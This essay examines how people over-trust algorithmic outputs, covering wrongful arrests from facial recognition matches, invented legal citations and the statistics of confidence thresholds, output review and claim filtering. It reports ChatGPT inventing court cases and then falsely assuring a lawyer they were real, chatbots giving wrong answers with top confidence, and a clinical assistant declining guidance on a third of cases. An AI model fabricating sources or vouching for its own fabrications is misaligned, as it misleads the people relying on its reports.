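The same office had already run the search that led to Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. WUSF's *An AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that the software returned Dillon as a 93% match. He lived more than 300 miles away, but an employee had described the suspect as a regular customer. A search of number-plate records did not find Dillon's vehicles in the area around the date of the crime. When an officer phoned him, he denied involvement and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose.

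Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The details of the investigation come mainly from his lawsuit, and no court has yet tested them. He alleges that the lead officer left the evidence in his favour out of the warrant application, which would be a commission error.

The sheriff's office declined to comment on the lawsuit. Sheriff T.K. Waters had earlier said of Dillon's case that he would probably kick a detective out of his office for bringing him a face match as the only grounds for an arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, did not answer Wired's request for comment, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*.

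In an earlier Jacksonville case, in 2015, detectives searched FACES with a poor photograph of a man who had sold $50 of crack cocaine, according to the ACLU. The software gave its match with Willie Allen Lynch a low confidence score, but an analyst still sent officers his photograph and criminal history and named him as the likely culprit. Officers can't take a low score into account if the analyst doesn't pass it on. Lynch maintained that the match was false.

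Angela Lipps spent longer in custody than Richardson or Dillon. A woman had used false identification to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota, and police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a face search that matched her to Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. Federal marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025. She spent nearly four months in jail in Tennessee and about two more in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that her bank records, which her lawyer obtained after her arrest, showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. By the time she was released on Christmas Eve, she could not pay her bills, and she lost her home, her car and her dog.

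It isn't clear which picture the police searched with. Biometric Update refers to surveillance video of the woman at the bank. Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, which summarises Lipps's complaint, links the match to a fake ID instead. If the software had matched the photograph on the ID, even a correct result would have shown only whose picture the thief was using, as in Nick's case.

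Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, first responded that his department did not have face recognition software and that prosecutors had found enough evidence to charge Lipps. After she sued, the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, said that the arrest may have been wrong but did not break the law, and that investigators had used the match alongside other methods. In the same filing, the city acknowledged that its police had no written policy or in-house training on face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

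The Fargo police relied on a search that another agency had run, which made the result harder for them to judge. A Reno police officer described a similar practice in a deposition for a Nevada lawsuit. The officer testified that the department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. After attending training on the technology, the officer said they would not make the same decision again.

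### Why a line-up repeats the match

In both Florida cases of mistaken identity, a witness picked the wrong man from a set of photographs. The software had searched millions of faces for the one most like the culprit's, so an innocent man it selected would naturally look familiar to a witness. The police could therefore mistake the witness's agreement with the software for independent evidence.

The other photographs in the lineup make the problem worse. Police choose them to resemble the suspect, and the software picked the suspect because he resembled the culprit. He is therefore likely to be the closest match to the witness's memory. The ACLU makes this argument in Dillon's case and adds that the employee who chose his photograph had not seen the crime.

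A calculation with invented numbers shows how much weaker a witness's identification can be when face recognition found the suspect. Suppose the police think there is a 20% chance that their suspect is guilty, or odds of 1 to 4. A witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the line-up. If the suspect came from an anonymous tip and is innocent, he may look no more like the culprit than the others, and the witness picks him 10% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by 60/10, or 6, and raises the probability to 60%. If face recognition found the suspect, the witness might pick an innocent man 50% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds by only 60/50, or 1.2, and raises the probability to 23%.

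A detective who gives the second identification as much weight as the first makes the same mistake as the radiologists who treated two readings of one X-ray as independent. A line-up can still be useful when the witness rejects the suspect. In the same example, a rejection after a face match lowers the chance of guilt from 20% to about 17%, and a rejection by a witness who saw the culprit clearly could lower it much further.

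An officer who compares the two photographs relies on the same resemblance that produced the match. People aren't especially good at this task either. The ACLU cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional facial examiners in simulated searches.

Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested, the city's detectives may not base a line-up on a face match alone, according to Eurasia Review. A match and the resulting line-up are also not enough for an arrest warrant. The article proposes a useful general test, which is to remove the software's suggestion from the file and see what evidence still connects the person to the crime. In Richardson's case, there would apparently have been none.

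### Osorio v. Kilmer

On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky decided *Osorio v. Kilmer*, which involved a match not backed by even a line-up. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account in Spanish, sets out the facts as the plaintiff alleges them. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The cashier thought his licence was fake and refused, and cameras recorded his face clearly.

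Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the video through face recognition software, which returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded that both belonged to the same man. Osorio and the suspect were both Black and had facial hair, but their head shapes, haircuts, features and skin tones were different. Kilmer's sworn complaint said that the men matched and that he had found the photograph with "investigative tools", without mentioning face recognition.

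Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he was held until he made bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May after he showed that he was at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based on the written claims before either side gathers evidence. Judge S. Chad Meredith let the suit proceed. Some reports describe this as a refusal to dismiss the suit, which has much the same practical effect. The judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, so his decision does not establish that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges.

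An arrest warrant normally protects an officer from a claim of false arrest. It doesn't if the officer knowingly or recklessly made false or misleading statements to obtain it and the rest of the application would not have justified an arrest. Only the photographs connected Osorio to the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge found "good reason" to believe the court would have refused the warrant if it had been given a full account of how Kilmer identified Osorio. Under the department's own policy, a match was only a lead and could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

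Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which shields officials from personal liability unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no earlier case had prohibited an arrest based only on face recognition. Meredith replied that no such case was needed when the violation was obvious. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by robbed a bank, and then tells a court that he used "investigative tools". The judge accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy but thought that trusting either without question was much the same. He did not rule out granting Kilmer immunity later if the evidence supports him.

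The ruling concerns an arrest based on an uncorroborated face recognition match and a failure to tell the court where the identification came from. It does not prevent police from using face recognition to find suspects. The failure to disclose the source may be harder to detect than the lack of corroboration. The court that issued the warrant and the grand jury could not allow for the software's errors if no one had told them about the software.

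Police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid in 2022 for thefts in Louisiana after face recognition software misidentified him. The warrant application attributed the identification to "a credible source" and did not disclose that the source was software. A detective in another city then used the identification to obtain a second warrant, so a single match looked like separate identifications by two police forces. Reid spent six days in jail, and the sheriff's office agreed to pay him $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

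Courts have not always sided with people in this position. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after face recognition put her in a line-up and the victim picked her. In August 2025, a federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her suit (White, *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*). The judge said Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The judge also said the officer had not been immediately aware of evidence that would have cleared her. Her lawyer said he would appeal. The line-up may explain much of the difference from Osorio's case, so evidence that adds little to a face match can still matter a great deal in court.

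### How often does it happen?

The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face matches, and more than half involved a line-up in which the witness chose the wrong person. These cases show that an incorrect match can go undetected through a warrant application and a grand jury. They also show that a written policy isn't enough to prevent wrongful arrests, since Florence and Jacksonville Beach both had rules describing a match as only a lead.

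These cases can't show how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest, because that would require knowing the number of searches. British police run more than 25,000 searches of stored images a month on their national database, according to Eurasia Review, so a handful of known errors could be a tiny share of the total. But some errors also go uncounted. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, and her case didn't become public until April 2026. The ACLU's list omits Osorio, and someone who pleads guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail may never appear on any list.

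The line-up figure has a similar limitation. If a witness rejected a false match, police probably made no arrest, so the case wouldn't be counted. Witnesses may therefore pick the wrong person in fewer than half of all such line-ups, even though they did so in more than half of the known wrongful arrests.

The cases also do not establish that automation bias caused each arrest. Haste, poor supervision or a determination to close the case could have led to the same arrests. A fair test would follow a random sample of face searches from the original picture to the final outcome, including searches that produced no useful lead.

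### Asking a chatbot to check itself

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer Steven Schwartz made a mistake much like the one with the line-ups. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and in 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. When he asked about the others, it said they were also real and could be found in legal databases. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

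Schwartz checked the false cases by asking the same program that had produced them, so its reassurance was not independent evidence. A chatbot's statement that a case exists is generated text, like the confidence percentages discussed earlier. Searching for the case in one of the databases that ChatGPT mentioned would have shown that it wasn't there.

Companies that sell legal research software tried to reduce hallucinations by having their products retrieve documents from a legal database before writing an answer, and some advertised citations free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with about 200 legal questions. The products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of them, less often than GPT-4 alone. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a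 source that didn't support its claims, so an answer could link to a real judgment and still misstate what the court had decided.

The companies have changed their products since 2024, and the underlying language models have improved, so these percentages are too old to guide a choice of product today. But the distinction between a real citation and a correct one still applies. A "verified" mark may show only that software has found the case in a database. Finding out whether the case supports the statement and is still good law usually means reading the judgment and checking for later decisions and changes in legislation.

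More recent research on Indian law suggests that AI models are still weak at using legal authorities. In a test by Juvekar and colleagues, leading models did well on objective examinations, but lawyers who graded the models' longer answers found failures in what the researchers call "authority discipline".

Researchers and journalists also track court filings with invented citations, many of which are listed in the AI Hallucination Cases Database. Like the list of wrongful arrests, the database includes only discovered failures, so it misses invented citations that nobody looks up. A growing total could mean that lawyers are making more errors, that more of them are using AI, or that judges and opponents have become better at finding the errors. To estimate how often filings contain invented citations, researchers would need to check the citations in a random sample of filings.

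### Sixty contract problems and 380 law students

In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). The chatbots were ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Meta AI through WhatsApp, and Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers. The problems came from established cases, with names and dates removed. Each chatbot had to answer as a senior judge, give a definite verdict and rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

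For the fourth column below, the researchers divided the number of wrong answers with a confidence of 9 or 10 by all 60 answers. A lawyer looking at a confident answer needs to know instead what share of confident answers are wrong. The paper doesn't report how many answers had a confidence of 9 or 10, but there can be at most 60 minus the number of wrong answers with lower confidence. The last column uses that maximum to calculate the lowest possible share.

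| Chatbot | Wrong answers | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | Share of all 60 answers | Minimum error rate among answers marked 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 31.7% |

All of Meta AI's wrong answers had a confidence score of 9 or 10, so a lawyer who checked only its less confident answers would have found none of the errors. The same approach would have found three of ChatGPT's seven errors and five of Perplexity's 14. ChatGPT had the highest average confidence score, at 9.4, but was also right most often.

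Perplexity searches the web, but it still misstated a statute. In the problem, a buyer hired someone else to complete a transaction after the seller broke the contract, without first giving the seller written notice. The statute requires at least 30 days' notice, but Perplexity described a seven-day period that doesn't exist. On another problem, Meta AI relied on a Supreme Court ruling that the court had recalled in late 2024, and gave its answer a confidence of 10. Because the ruling was real, the citation would have passed a check that only looked for it in a database.

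John and colleagues suggest that the large number of older judgments in the training text biases chatbots towards outdated law. They acknowledge that they couldn't test this from the outside, and their results support it only weakly. On ten problems about a 2018 change in the law, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. On ten problems about damages and contract terms, which tested established law, each got only one more right.

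The test may also have raised the chatbots' stated confidence, as the researchers recognise. They told the chatbots to answer like a Supreme Court judge and give a definite verdict, even on a question where the law was unsettled and a good answer would have said so. With 60 problems, the results are imprecise. ChatGPT's 6.7% is compatible with an underlying rate of about 2% to 16%, and Meta AI's 31.7% with one of about 20% to 45%. None of the three was a specialised legal research product, and the results may not apply to other areas of law.

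The researchers also surveyed 380 law students in India, nearly 79% of whom said they had come across a citation invented by an AI. Those who had seen several rated their own habit of checking citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had seen none. John and colleagues suggest that students start checking after being caught out. But it could equally be that students who check more find more invented citations, while those who never check believe they haven't seen any.

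The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers. It included no chatbot answers, so it can't establish whether a confidence score of 9 or 10 would have made the students less likely to check. But it suggests that knowing the risk isn't enough to make students check regularly. About 82% knew that submitting invented cases could lead to punishment for contempt of court, and 53% said they checked AI output only "sometimes". Those groups must overlap, so at least a third of the students knew about the penalty and still didn't check regularly.

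## Setting the threshold, and the rare valid outputs it withholds

An organisation that can't count on its staff to check doubtful outputs can have the software withhold outputs with reliability scores below a chosen threshold. A supplier's default can't suit every customer, because the best threshold depends on how much good a correct output does and how much harm a wrong one does.

### The break-even probability

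Let *b* be the benefit of releasing a correct output, *c* the cost of releasing a wrong one and *p* the probability that the output is correct. If withholding counts as zero, releasing the output is worth, on average,

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is above zero when

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 9, the threshold is 0.9, and nine correct outputs make up for one wrong one. Clinicians or lawyers may find it easier to choose this number of correct outputs than to pick a threshold directly, and each determines the other.

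Suppose the output names a rare disease that the doctor would probably have missed. A correct output is then worth more, say *b* = 3, and the threshold falls to 0.75. If the diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right, releasing it is worth 0.6 on average, but software with a single threshold of 0.9 would withhold it.

Rarity alone doesn't justify a lower threshold. If a wrong diagnosis of the rare disease led to a dangerous treatment, *c* might be 27, and the threshold would be back at 0.9. The threshold also depends on the form of the output. A suggestion to order a cheap blood test does little harm if wrong, so with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 0.25.

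The formula also leaves out any harm from withholding an output. Staff may have to do the work by hand, or may take a missing output to mean that the software found nothing. If that harm is *w*, the threshold becomes (*c* − *w*)/(*b* + *c*). With *w* = 0.5 and the original values, it falls from 0.9 to 0.85.

Finally, *p* has to be a real probability, so a face-match score or a raw risk score can't go into the formula until a local test has shown how often outputs with that score are right. Even a calibrated score may not work with a given threshold. Badu's formula for PoP never gives a risk below 0.47, so a threshold of 0.9 would withhold everything.

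### Adding a reviewer

Instead of releasing or withholding an output, the organisation can send it to a person. Let *k* be the cost of a review and *r* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and assume that the reviewer never rejects a correct one. Review is then worth

*pb* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*c* − *k*.

Review is better than withholding when this is above zero, and better than immediate release when *p* is below 1 − *k*/(*rc*). The table uses *c* = 9 and *k* = 0.2.

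| Reviewer | Benefit of a correct output | Withhold below | Review between | Release above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Catches half the errors | 1 | 0.855 | 0.855 and 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Catches every error | 3 | 0.067 | 0.067 and 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Catches half the errors | 3 | 0.627 | 0.627 and 0.956 | 0.956 |

If 100 outputs each have an 80% chance of being correct and *b* = 1, a perfect reviewer releases the 80 correct ones and stops the 20 wrong ones, for a total value of 60 after the cost of the reviews. A reviewer who catches half the errors also releases ten wrong outputs, which lowers the total to −30. With that reviewer, the organisation would do better to withhold all 100, even though 80 are correct.

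An over-trusting reviewer therefore causes valid outputs to be withheld, as well as letting errors through. The reviewer in this example never rejects a correct output, but misses so many errors that withholding is the better choice for any output scoring below 0.855. An organisation that overestimates its reviewers will keep sending them outputs that it should withhold. With *b* = 1, review isn't worthwhile at any score if the reviewer catches fewer than about 22% of errors.

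The calculation assumes that a reviewer catches the same share of errors whatever the score. A reassuring score may well make the reviewer less careful, which would lower the point at which immediate release becomes the better option.

### Coverage and error

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces selective prediction, in which a model can decline to answer, to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rules for trading off errors against withheld answers. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener described the problem as a trade-off between coverage and the error rate among released outputs.

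Suppose software sorts 1,000 outputs by score into five bands of 200. From the highest band to the lowest, 198, 194, 180, 150 and 100 outputs are correct. The last column below uses *b* = 1 and *c* = 9.

| Outputs released | Coverage | Released outputs that are wrong | Correct outputs withheld | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 200 | 20% | 1.0% | 624 | 180 |
| Top 400 | 40% | 2.0% | 430 | 320 |
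| Top 600 | 60% | 4.7% | 250 | 320 |
| Top 800 | 80% | 9.8% | 100 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 17.8% | 0 | −780 |

The top 800 outputs are right slightly more than 90% of the time, so a manager who compared their average accuracy with the break-even point of 90% would release them all. But the fourth band is right only 75% of the time, and releasing it loses 300 of the 320 gained from the bands above it. The threshold applies to each output, while an accuracy target such as "at least 90% correct" applies to the whole released set, which can meet the target even if its lowest-scoring outputs aren't worth releasing.

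A buyer also needs to know the coverage to judge a low error rate, because any supplier can lower the rate by having its system answer fewer questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same coverage. A buyer choosing between two products can ask for the same comparison.

When a score discriminates poorly, a stricter threshold discards much of the good material along with the bad. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a phone and searches 87 guideline documents before it answers. Ren tested whether a cut-off on similarity could separate useful passages from useless ones. About a fifth of the candidate passages contained complete and specific guidance. A loose cut-off kept 90% of these good passages, but they made up only 26% of everything it kept. The strictest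 cut-off raised that share to 41% but discarded three-quarters of the good passages. Ren decided that no cut-off was good enough to use.

Badu gives a similar figure for PoP. At the threshold that catches 90% of wrong answers on TruthfulQA, only 54.2% of flagged answers are wrong. If half the test answers were wrong, that threshold would flag about 76% of the correct ones. But Badu also reports a precision of 22.4% for another detector at the same recall, which is possible only if less than a quarter of the answers were wrong. PoP would then flag at most about 24% of the correct answers. A hospital that withheld every flagged answer would need to know which figure is closer, but the paper doesn't give enough information to tell.

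### Why rare truths score low

A language model is trained on fewer examples of rare subjects, so it tends to spread its probability over more possible answers when dealing with them. A score based on token probabilities then falls, even if the model's answer is right.

Disagreement among repeated answers has a similar effect. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) test several scores, including one that asks the model for five more answers and counts how many contain the same claim. For a child with a long fever, four of the five answers might say "viral infection" and one might say "Kawasaki disease", a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. If the child has Kawasaki disease, the correct diagnosis scores one out of five and the wrong one scores four.

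Other scores depend on finding a source. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) multiply each retrieved passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, and use the highest product as the claim's score. A true claim scores close to zero if the search returns nothing like it. In Ren's documents, 3.5% of a set of clinical questions from Kenya had no relevant passage, and 10.6% had none that was complete and specific. Retrieval also depended on wording. A question about a pregnant patient's "severe nausea" retrieved a passage that named suitable drugs, but the same question with the medical term "hyperemesis gravidarum" retrieved a definition and a student exercise, although the documents contained the right passage.

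A low score for a rare subject can be correct, since models make more errors about rare subjects. If rare outputs marked 60% are right 60% of the time, the score is accurate and recalibrating it won't help. The organisation then needs better sources, a reviewer or a good reason to set *b* higher. If rare outputs marked 60% are right 80% of the time, the score underrates them, and a separate calibration for rare subjects would let some of them pass the threshold at no extra risk.

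An overall pass rate can hide how many rare valid outputs a threshold removes. Suppose 950 of 1,000 valid outputs are about common subjects and 50 are about rare ones. If the threshold lets through 90% of the common outputs and 40% of the rare ones, the overall pass rate is 87.5%, even though 30 of the 50 rare outputs are withheld.

| Valid outputs | Total | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
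| Common | 950 | 855 | 95 |
| Rare | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 875 | 125 |

The overall pass rate is 87.5%, but the software withholds 60% of the rare valid outputs. Even if it withheld all of them, the overall rate would fall only to 85.5%, and few people would notice that change on a monthly report. If a rare output is worth three times as much as a common one, the 30 rare losses account for almost half of the lost benefit.

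### How withholding affects different groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested whether withholding uncertain predictions helps everyone equally. They used five sets of photographs, texts and X-rays in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can therefore learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients who don't have one. These patients may not have been diagnosed yet.

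Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models withheld more predictions, but the results were much worse for the group with the lowest accuracy. That group's accuracy fell when the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of faces. On three other datasets, including the X-rays, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. It rose steadily only on a task about pairs of sentences, from 65% to 75% when the model withheld half its predictions. On the same task, accuracy for the next-lowest group rose from 77% to 95%.

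A confidence threshold can lower accuracy for a group when the model makes many confident errors about it. Suppose the model gives 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, with high confidence in all the wrong answers but only half the correct ones. A threshold that withholds the low-confidence answers leaves 40 correct and 20 wrong, so accuracy drops from 80% to 67%.

Jones and colleagues chose datasets with known misleading clues, so their results show what can happen but not how often. They also found a partial remedy. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for each group from the start, withholding improved accuracy for every group. This training requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

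*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that coverage is equal across groups at every threshold if and only if the score is statistically independent of the group. So if a score tends to be lower for rare diseases than for common ones, some threshold will withhold outputs about rare diseases more often, although a particular threshold may withhold both at the same rate.

Setting a separate threshold for each group, so that all have the same maximum error rate, doesn't solve the problem either. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that a group with more errors will still receive fewer answers, and recommends monitoring both answer rates and error rates for each group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that withholding low-confidence outputs affects small subgroups most, and that checks on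 a few broad groups won't reveal this. For example, a hospital that compares only men with women could miss a problem affecting patients with one rare metabolic disease.

### Deleting claims until a guarantee holds

Software can also withhold part of an answer. Mohri and Hashimoto split an answer into claims, score each one and delete those that score below a threshold. They choose the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to provide a guarantee about new ones.

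For each of *n* labelled answers, the method records the highest score that any false claim received. It sorts these *n* scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

*m* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where 1 − α is the target, such as 95%, and the brackets mean rounding up. If a new answer resembles the labelled ones, its own highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 positions in the order. The chance that the threshold is high enough to exclude it is therefore at least *m*/(*n* + 1), which is never below the target.

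The guarantee can require a very high threshold when there are few labelled answers. Rehman and Yeh used 30. With a target of 95%, *m* = 30, so the threshold is the highest of the 30 scores, and a single false claim with a very high score sets it for every later answer.

Their results for GPT-6 Luna, a recent commercial model, show how much the method can delete. The last column is an estimate from their figures, and it is approximate because they averaged the share of claims kept and the share of supported claims differently.

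| Questions | Target | Questions that still got an answer | Claims kept | Kept claims that were supported | Supported claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 76% | 0% |
| Natural Questions | 80% | 79% | 63% | 87% | 28% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 51% | 36% | 89% | 58% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 17% | 11% | 90% | 87% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 36% | 24% | 97% | 74% |
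| TriviaQA | 95% | 51% | 43% | 97% | 52% |

On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, raising the target from 80% to 95% increased the share of supported claims by only three percentage points but cut the share of questions answered from 79% to 17%. The guarantee also counts an empty answer as a success, because it contains no false claim. Of the answers people would have received at the 95% target, only 89% were fully supported, so labeling them "95% guaranteed" would mislead readers even though the method had met its target.

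Rehman and Yeh used only 60 questions from each set, and GPT-6 Luna judged the support for its own claims, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger test with human judges. Older results also vary widely. Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of GPT-4's biographies without a false claim from about 25% to about 80% by removing around half the claims. In one example, GPT-4 listed four people called John Estes, and the filtered answer mentioned only the best known, a blues musician. Mohri and Hashimoto say the original answers contained many falsehoods, but anyone looking for one of the other three men would have had nothing to check.

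Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found larger deletions on medical questions answered by GPT-3.5. A 90% guarantee kept 24% of the claims on average, or 39% with a better combination of scores. They also tested an approach that keeps at least 70% of the claims in most answers but states a lower probability that all the remaining claims are right. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee left nearly all of it. A doctor can work with the longer answer, marked 63%, if there is time to check it.

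The same paper comes closest to measuring what happens to rare subjects. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write biographies of people with Wikipedia pages and grouped the people by page views. With Mohri and Hashimoto's method, the guarantee held on average but not for every group, and answers about obscure people were less reliable. A corrected method made the guarantee hold for each group by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. The most obscure group made up only 1.5% of the biographies, so its losses would barely change an average.

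That experiment counted all the claims the filter kept, true and false, and allowed up to three false ones per biography. It therefore doesn't show how many true statements about obscure people the filter deleted. A direct test would label the true claims about rare and common subjects before filtering, then count how many of each the filter kept.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had much of what such a test needs. They measured the share of true claims that survived filtering, which was low at strict targets with every score they tried, and their data included 198 lesser-known people. But they used those people to study the effect of giving the model a reference text. Given the person's Wikipedia page, a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote biographies about as good as those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Better sources may therefore preserve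 more rare true claims than a better threshold would.

Chen and colleagues also found that the guarantee could fail when the labelled answers came from a different model than the new ones. When they replaced some true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones, reliability fell below the target again. Adding enough false claims to the labelled answers brought reliability back to the target but left many more answers empty.

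Deleting claims one at a time can also damage an argument. If the software removes the second step of a legal analysis, the conclusion may remain without its support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

### Flags for omissions and refusals

Some detectors flag outputs that contain nothing false. Ren used Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, to check whether answers stayed faithful to the guidelines. GPT-5 then reviewed every flagged answer and sorted the flags by cause. Lynx had marked omissions and refusals as hallucinations, along with real contradictions and unsupported additions. Ren puts Lynx's precision between 0.36 and 0.57, depending on which model wrote the answers and what instructions it was given.

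The paper's counts suggest a better result. For the model Ren chose, with its original instructions, GPT-5 classified 79 flagged answers as real hallucinations and 90 as omissions or refusals, which implies a precision of about 0.47. For the other combinations of model and instructions, the counts imply a precision between 0.59 and 0.93. No clinician checked GPT-5's judgments, so these figures are uncertain. But the categories show that if the assistant withheld every answer Lynx flagged, a midwife could miss a correct but incomplete answer, or sound advice to refer the patient to a doctor.

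A system can also withhold information without a threshold. With its original instructions, Ren's assistant avoided giving guidance on 33% of 312 clinical cases and told the nurse to send the patient to a doctor. New instructions cut this to 3% and raised the share of key facts in the answers from 14% to 28%, but potentially harmful answers also rose from 12.8% to 15.7%, according to an automated judge. The wording of the instructions caused this trade-off between coverage and error, so testing only the threshold would have missed it.

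### Withholding, flagging, ranking and referral

Withholding makes sense when a wrong output could do serious harm before anyone can check it, as with an automatic change to a drug dose. It is the only option that takes the decision away from the user entirely, so the software should at least show that it withheld something. Otherwise, a suppressed diagnosis looks the same as no diagnosis.

Flagging keeps the output visible, but people may reject it anyway. In the logic-puzzle experiment, about 86% of people with a wrong first answer kept it despite correct advice marked "low confidence". At that rate, flagging the 30 rare valid outputs in the example above would get only about four of them accepted. Professionals who can look up the answer should do better than members of the public solving a puzzle, but only if they have time to look it up.

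Ranking outputs avoids a cut-off and works well when a user can consider several together, such as possible diagnoses or search results in a legal database. A rare disease ranked sixth can still prompt a useful test, whereas a threshold might have removed it. But a long list takes more time to read, and the items at the bottom may get little attention. Ranking is also a poor fit for face recognition, because the culprit may not be in the database.

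Referral sends the output to someone who can investigate, which offers the best chance of saving a rare valid output. It can be worthwhile even at low scores. In the earlier calculation, with *b* = 3, a perfect reviewer is worth using when the chance of a correct output is only 7%. If the reviewer misses half the errors, that figure rises to 63%. A general reviewer who has never seen the disease may also reject a valid output for much the same reason that the software gave it a low score.

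An organisation can use different ones of these options for different types of output. A hospital might withhold doubtful doses, rank possible diagnoses and refer any rare diagnosis with a serious treatment to a specialist.

### Sampling the withheld pile

Staff see at least some of the errors that a threshold lets through, but they never see the correct outputs it withholds. The organisation has to look for those, which it can do only if the software stores withheld outputs.

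Lawyers use the elusion test for this. When software sorts documents for a lawsuit, they read a random sample of those it has set aside as irrelevant. The share that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate. Multiplying that rate by the number of documents set aside gives an estimate of how many relevant ones the software missed.

The same method works for withheld AI outputs. Suppose the pile contains the 125 valid outputs from the earlier example and 175 wrong ones. An expert who checks 60 of the 300 at random will find about 25 valid ones, or 42%, which suggests about 125 in the whole pile. The estimate could be off by about 35 in either direction, but it is precise enough to show that the threshold withholds many valid outputs.

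It is much less precise for rare subjects. A sample of 60 will contain about six rare valid outputs. If the expert finds exactly six, the pile could hold anywhere from about 15 to nearly 60. Rare subjects therefore need a sample of their own. If 70 of the 300 withheld outputs concern rare subjects, the expert can check all 70 in not much more time than the random sample took, and will find exactly 30 valid ones. In a bigger system, the expert would draw a separate random sample from each group. The total number of valid outputs withheld is then

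Σ *N*ₖ*v*ₖ,

where *N*ₖ is the number of withheld outputs in group *k* and *v*ₖ is the share of that group's sample that is valid.

Someone should decide what counts as rare before looking at any scores. A hospital could use how common a disease is, and a law office how often courts have cited a case. The expert also has to check released outputs from the same rare group, because withholding 30 valid outputs would be a small loss if the software had released 3,000 and a severe one if it had released 20.

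The expert should review withheld and released outputs in one batch, without knowing which are which. Otherwise the expert may defer to the software's decision, and the audit will repeat the bias it is supposed to detect.

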